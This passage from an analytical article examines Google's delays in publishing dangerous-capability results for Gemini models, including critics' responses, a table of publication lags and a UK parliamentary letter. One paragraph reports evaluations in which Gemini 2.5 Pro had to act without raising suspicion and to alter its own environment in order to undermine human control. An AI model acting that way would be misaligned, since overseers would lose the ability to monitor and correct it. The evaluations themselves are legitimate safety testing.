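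Google published its Gemini 3 report after California enacted the law but before it took effect. Google may have been preparing for the new duty, responding to the criticism of 2.5 Pro, or both. By the time Google released Argon, the law barred a company of its size from releasing a new frontier model to the public and publishing the risk results weeks later.

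## The use of Gemini 1.5 as a precedent in April 2025

No such law bound Google on 25 March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing anything about the model's safety. Google called the release experimental, but anyone could use the model for free, according to PauseAI's timeline of the case, *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Within days Google extended access to everyone who used Gemini without paying, a group of several hundred million people, and explained on X that it wanted to get its "most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", TIME later reported.

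### Criticism and replies

The newsletter Transformer called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. It emphasized the risk of biological weapons because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models were close to being able to help people build them, and 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models.

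On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she said that Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. But Google had just given the model to every free user, so it is hard to call the release limited.

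Nolan and Kahn reported in Fortune that Google had still not published the card a week after the spokesperson's statement. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told them that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that companies unable to keep even their most basic transparency promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

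Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Bankston called it "meager documentation" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". This denial is defensible because none of the commitments sets a deadline for publishing results, but it doesn't address the complaint that people were using the model without those results.

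Google published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, 34 days after the release, when it replaced the card with a 17-page version. The technical report followed in June, probably close to general availability, since Google was still calling 2.5 Pro a preview early that month. Nolan, however, wrote that the report came months after the full version of the model.

Bankston suggested that the results were missing either because Google had not finished its safety tests or because it now had a policy of withholding results until all its users had the model. In the April card, Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among evaluations "held prior to release". In the 9 May edition, it removed the last three words and described the framework tests in a separate section. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April had mentioned only development and assurance evaluations, which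 Google lists separately from the framework tests. These details may mean that the framework tests were unfinished at release, but they are not conclusive, because Google reworded much of that page in May. If Google did release 2.5 Pro before finishing the new tests, that is when it would have most needed its reassuring Gemini 2.0 results.

### One critic's comparison

The comparison with Gemini 1.5 seems to come from a single critic, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group. TechCrunch reported his remark on 17 April, and other outlets repeated it. Bazmi (2025), in *Google’s AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report*, wrote that Woodside was glad to see any report but doubted that Google would follow up regularly. Woodside said Google had last shared dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Gülen (2025), in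 *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, gave the same dates but wrote that Woodside questioned Google's commitment to timely safety evaluations.

Both articles paraphrase this part of TechCrunch's report, so they count as one source and his exact words are uncertain. He doesn't call the earlier delay a precedent or a habit in either version. He said he hoped Google's promise of more reports was real, and he wanted the reports to cover models not yet released to the public.

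The other critics based their arguments mainly on Google's promises. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also appeared in the TechCrunch article, as IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* confirms. According to Bazmi, he complained that the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card was sparse and weeks late. There is no record of Wildeford, Transformer or Bankston citing the Gemini 1.5 delay.

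Some of the criticism may also have been mistaken. Bazmi and Gülen both reported that experts had criticized the card for not mentioning the Frontier Safety Framework, but a surviving copy dated 16 April lists tests under the framework. The experts may have missed the line, or Google may have added it after they read the card.

### Testing the argument

Woodside's remark is short, but the argument it suggests runs roughly as follows:

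1. Google published the Gemini 1.5 results months late.
2. It then published no new results until April 2025, although it had released Gemini 2.0 in the meantime.
3. Late publication is therefore a habit at Google.
4. Outsiders should therefore doubt Google when it promises that a report is coming.

Gemini 1.5 is a weaker precedent than "February to June" suggests. Critics of 2.5 Pro measured its delay from the day the public got the model, and the same method should apply to 1.5. Google had published the 1.5 results by the end of May, between two weeks and two months after the public preview. Google was late both times, but the 1.5 delay appears similar to the 34-day delay for 2.5 Pro.

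The gap after Gemini 1.5 is more damaging. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, reports in its *Gemini 2.0 Flash Security Report* (2025) that Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash, the fast model of the next generation, generally available on 5 February 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, 69 days later, and leaves dangerous-capability results to separate reports. Doshi's explanation for 2.5 Pro can't excuse this gap, because Google had already declared 2.0 Flash final.

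The first results for the 2.0 generation appeared as comparison figures in the model card for its successor, probably on 28 April. Google had also promised a technical report for each model family, but it never published a separate one for 2.0. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers both generations, but it came out in June, more than four months after 2.0 Flash became generally available.

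Google was presumably testing during this period. Mowshowitz noted in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* that the new Frontier Safety Framework called for fresh tests every three months. At that pace, Google would have finished about three rounds in the roughly eleven months between the Gemini 1.5 results and the next ones. The complaint is about what Google told people using the models. It would be unfair to say Google neglected the work, since it did test Gemini 2.0 and its researchers described a new hacking benchmark in a 2025 paper.

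The published figures also went out of date. Google said in a footnote to the May 2025 card that 1.5 Pro's performance on its hacking tests had "increased significantly" since the Gemini 1.5 report, probably because of further training and better scaffolding. So for some of those eleven months, the only public scores understated what a widely available model could do.

Whether late publication was a habit is easier to judge from all four generations than from Gemini 1.5 alone:

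| Model | Opened to the public | First detailed results | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 6 December 2023 | March 2024 | 86–116 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Probably April 2024 | 14–31 May 2024 | 14–60 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 5 February 2025 or earlier | Probably 28 April 2025 | At least 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 34 |

In all four cases, Google published the detailed results after the public could use the model, which is enough to call this its normal practice at the time. But Gemini 1.5 had the shortest or second-shortest lag, so Gemini 2.0 would have been a better example for Woodside.

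Google could defend the delay as a policy of waiting until a model is nearly final before publishing results. That would fit 1.5 Pro, whose results came out by the day after general availability, and 2.5 Pro, whose results came out weeks before general availability, but not 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available for almost three months when the first 2.0 results appeared.

On 2 April the spokesperson called the card "forthcoming", and Google published it two weeks later. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon", and it published the results after another 12 days. The paper it had called "upcoming" for Gemini 1.0 also appeared. On this record, someone reading the card in April 2025 had good reason to doubt that Google would publish a promised report promptly, but little reason to doubt that it would publish one.

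At least in Bazmi's account, Woodside doubted that Google would publish follow-ups regularly. He had a point, because by 9 May Google had removed its promise to report on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

### What the delayed results contained

The results for 2.5 Pro were more serious than those for Gemini 1.5. The model passed the alert threshold for "cyber uplift", meaning help to human attackers. At the critical level, a model would cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more compared with the AI tools of 2024.

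To estimate this, Google had built a set of challenges based on real attacks. They cover gathering information about a target, writing attack software, using existing hacking tools and staying hidden. The hard challenges are set at the level of an experienced security professional. The March version of 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. On Google's older capture-the-flag exercises, it solved 75 of 76 easy challenges and 10 of 13 medium ones, but only 1 of 13 hard ones.

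Google concluded that the model still lacked some skills needed for real operations, but wrote that revisions "in the next few months" might reach the critical level. It therefore planned to test more often and was speeding up its work on safeguards.

Results in other areas were less alarming. Experts found 2.5 Pro's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects more detailed and accurate than those of Gemini 2.0. Some were potentially usable, but the model did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. Google added that users could already get many of the same ideas from 2.0. That is reassuring about 2.5 Pro but less so about 2.0, which Google had released without publishing any such results.

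In tests of whether a model could undermine human control, 2.5 Pro solved two of five challenges that required it to act without raising suspicion, and two of 11 that required it to understand and change its own working environment. On machine-learning research tasks, it scored well below human experts on average, though its best attempts beat a good human-written solution.

In hindsight, the delay in publishing the Gemini 1.5 results did little harm because the results were mild. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had reached an alert threshold in Google's own tests, and outsiders did not learn of this until 28 April, although hundreds of millions of people could already use the model. Reaching the threshold doesn't mean a model is dangerous, and there is no evidence that the delay hurt anyone. But the warning would have been more useful earlier. Companies that defend computer networks, for example,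 could have used the weeks of delay to prepare for more capable attackers.

The warning also covered the model's next revisions, and Google released the first on 6 May, eight days after publishing the results. When Google repeated the hacking tests, the revision solved 13 medium challenges, up from 11, and four hard ones, as before. Google judged that it was still below the critical level. Outsiders therefore had about a week to ask questions before the revision came out. If the lag had been as long as for Gemini 2.0, the results would have come out in mid-June, well after the revision.

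A release-day deadline could push staff to rush the tests or drop more important safety work. Allowing a month after release might be a reasonable compromise, and Google would have missed that deadline by only a few days. But Google had not set a deadline, so in early April nobody outside the company could tell whether to expect the results in days or months.

### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 UK parliamentarians asked Google DeepMind to commit to a timetable, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter now has 63 signatories, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights.

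The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, especially the promise to be open about the role of outside testers. They rejected the defence that the model was "experimental", arguing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to define deployment as public access, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

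Their account was incomplete. They wrote that only a minimal model card had appeared, a month after release. Google had published the card after 22 days and much fuller results on 28 April. They were right that Google had still not named its outside testers in those documents. They did not mention Gemini 1.5, and the "dangerous precedent" they feared was 2.5 Pro.

PauseAI UK could have chosen another company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

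A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said Google's models undergo rigorous checks "by UK AISI and other third-party testers" as part of their development, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it on 25 March.

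This does not clearly break the Seoul commitments, which require companies to assess risks before deployment but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". However, it weakens the spokesperson's answer, because the institute could not have influenced the decision to release the model. Google also explained the institute's role five months late, in reply to a magazine.

Google's earlier record on outside testing may have been better. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, but did not say whether it did so before release. The independent groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro may also have finished before its public preview.
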